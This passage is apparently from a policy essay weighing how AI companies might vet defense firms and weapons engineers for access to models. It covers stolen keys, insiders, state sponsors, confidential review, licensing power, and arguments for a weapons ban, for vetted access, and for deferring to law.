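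Four months later, an automated review finds references to a gun mount in the tracker's test data. The AI company pauses the tracker project but leaves the firm's other work alone. The firm explains that the defense contractor bought the tracker and that one engineer was helping to connect it to the gun. The engineer had broken the terms but had not tried to hide it. The firm stops using the model for the integration work, and the AI company restores the project after a week.

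A one-time identity check would have missed this because the firm and the engineer were who they claimed to be. The review caught the change of purpose because the files described it. If the engineer had labeled the mount a camera bracket, the review might have found nothing. The defense contractor also keeps the tracker that the model helped write, so revoking access limits only future help.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

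Criminals already steal access to AI models. Anthropic describes attackers who took keys for AI models from companies' software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The Cyber Verification Program now requires customers to replace such keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the attackers would have lost access within a week unless they stole the replacement key too. Physical security keys also make it harder to steal a login with a fake website.

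These measures work less well against spies inside a company's network, because an intruder who controls an engineer's computer can look like the engineer. The Russian group that stole a drone vision system's development kit also copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers. A verified account at such a company would be an attractive target, because it could hold the company's designs and give access to a less restricted model. The best defenses are to limit each account to its approved project and to watch for unusual activity.

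Resale is easier to limit than theft. Named users, user caps and company-managed accounts make it harder to sell access to many people, though an approved firm could still submit an outsider's questions as its own. OpenAI's contract terms make the firm pay for some of the damage, but that deters only firms with money to lose.

A weapons engineer could use their own approved account for a private project or for a foreign government. Verified access adds to the danger from insiders because a model could help them with work outside their specialty, although they can already copy their employer's drawings, which may be worth more than anything a model would write. Separate permissions for each project reduce the added risk more than a background check does, because the check covers only past conduct.

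### States that vet their own weapons programs

Identity checks are least useful when a government runs the weapons program. The Chinese electronic warfare researcher appears to have had real links to military research institutions. A Chinese official could truthfully have confirmed the researcher's employer and purpose, but that would not have settled whether an American company should help.

A company that offers verified access for defense work has to decide which governments are acceptable sponsors. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this to some extent by limiting where they offer their models and which governments they work with. They could adopt the lists in export law, which would make the choice less arbitrary. But they would still have to make political judgments, however well they check users' identities, because two allies of the United States can be rivals and an approved government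 can later use a weapon unlawfully.

### Small, foreign and wartime firms

A program that relies on credentials favors companies that already have them. A large contractor can show clearances, audited security controls and a compliance department. A start-up founded in Ukraine during the war might have a working interceptor but no business records older than six months, and might keep its address secret so that Russia can't bomb it. The start-up may need engineering help more urgently than the large contractor.

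A government agency or an established customer could vouch for the start-up, and the AI company could allow it only low-risk tasks until the checks are finished. Anthropic already gives some applicants a lower tier while it reviews their request for a higher one. But sponsorship makes small firms depend on larger ones that may be competitors. It also doesn't help firms in countries where the AI company doesn't offer the program, and OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in every region.

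### Confidential work

To detect misuse, an AI company has to keep some prompts and sometimes let people read them, but a defense contractor may be legally barred from showing its prompts to those reviewers. Screened American staff could review most export-controlled data, but classified projects would need separate systems and reviewers with security clearances.

Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for its business customers. Under this system, the customer stores the data on cloud systems it controls, automated checks look for misuse, and the customer normally does any human review itself. This protects trade secrets well, but it is weak protection against a dishonest company or a state weapons program, since the people reviewing the alerts may be the people who caused them. An independent auditor with the right clearance would be better for sensitive projects, though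 a 14-person firm might struggle to pay for one.

### AI companies as licensing bodies

If models become essential engineering tools, a small manufacturer could go out of business because its application for verified access was rejected. Existing terms give rejected firms little protection. OpenAI can suspend access to its cybersecurity program at its sole discretion without a refund, and its support staff can't explain a failed verification. The AI company might also compete with the applicant or partner with one of its rivals. OpenAI, for example, partners with Anduril on counter-drone systems.

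Published criteria, written reasons for rejections and an appeal to someone outside the company would deal with much of this. So would a shared standard, so that a firm approved once didn't have to start again with each developer. AI companies may resist because dishonest applicants can learn what to fake from detailed reasons. That concern is reasonable for automated fraud checks, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell a firm that its contract didn't cover the project.

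Governments could do the vetting instead. They have investigators, access to classified records and courts that can review their decisions. Governments can also abuse this power, as the California court found in Anthropic's case. A manufacturer that had angered an administration might prefer a private licensing body to a public one.

### No help with weapons for anyone

Some people would keep all weapons work off commercial models, however carefully a company vets the user. Vetting can confirm that an engineer works for a legitimate arms maker, but not whom the weapon will kill or whether the war will be just. A company can reasonably decide it doesn't want to share responsibility for those deaths. A general ban also means the company doesn't have to rank governments, and the ban is harder to weaken than a list of exceptions that grows with every new customer.

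A ban on all weapons work does the most harm to people who need protection. It covers interceptors that shoot down attack drones over a city, and it hurts a country with few engineers more than one with many. Determined attackers can still use open-weight models, even if those are less capable. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI consistently rejects all weapons work, since both support some military operations under government contracts. A ban is compatible with a program that only corrects wrongful refusals, because work on detectors and satellites would still be permitted and work on interceptors would not.

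### Help for vetted users

Supporters of vetted access point out that democracies will build weapons anyway, and they would rather have engineers use a monitored model than an unmonitored one. They also expect careful design and testing to make some weapons safer for bystanders. Misuse should be much rarer among vetted users, which weakens the case for strict filters. The cybersecurity programs show that companies can run such a system for thousands of people, but neither company publishes figures on how much misuse it lets through.

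This position assumes that the checks keep working after approval, when users' purposes can change and their accounts become worth stealing. It also assumes that the approved projects do more good than harm, which isn't certain even if every user is honest. If every vetted manufacturer designs missiles twice as fast, rival states may reach the next stage of an arms race sooner. The case for access is strongest for air defense and weakest for weapons used mainly to attack.

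### Leaving the matter to law

Others think AI companies should stop making these decisions and help with whatever the law allows. Elected governments already decide who may make weapons and where they may sell them, and a manufacturer can challenge an export decision in ways it can't challenge an AI company's filter. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that many of the most consequential questions about government AI "should be answered through the democratic process", with companies informing the decisions but not making them alone.

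Existing law leaves large gaps, however. Regulators haven't settled whether a model's answer counts as an export of technical data, and a weapons program is usually legal in the country that runs it. Even a company that follows only American law has to know who is asking and where they are. Leaving the matter to law would therefore still require verification, but it would change who writes the criteria and oblige AI companies to accept qualified arms makers that some of them would rather refuse.
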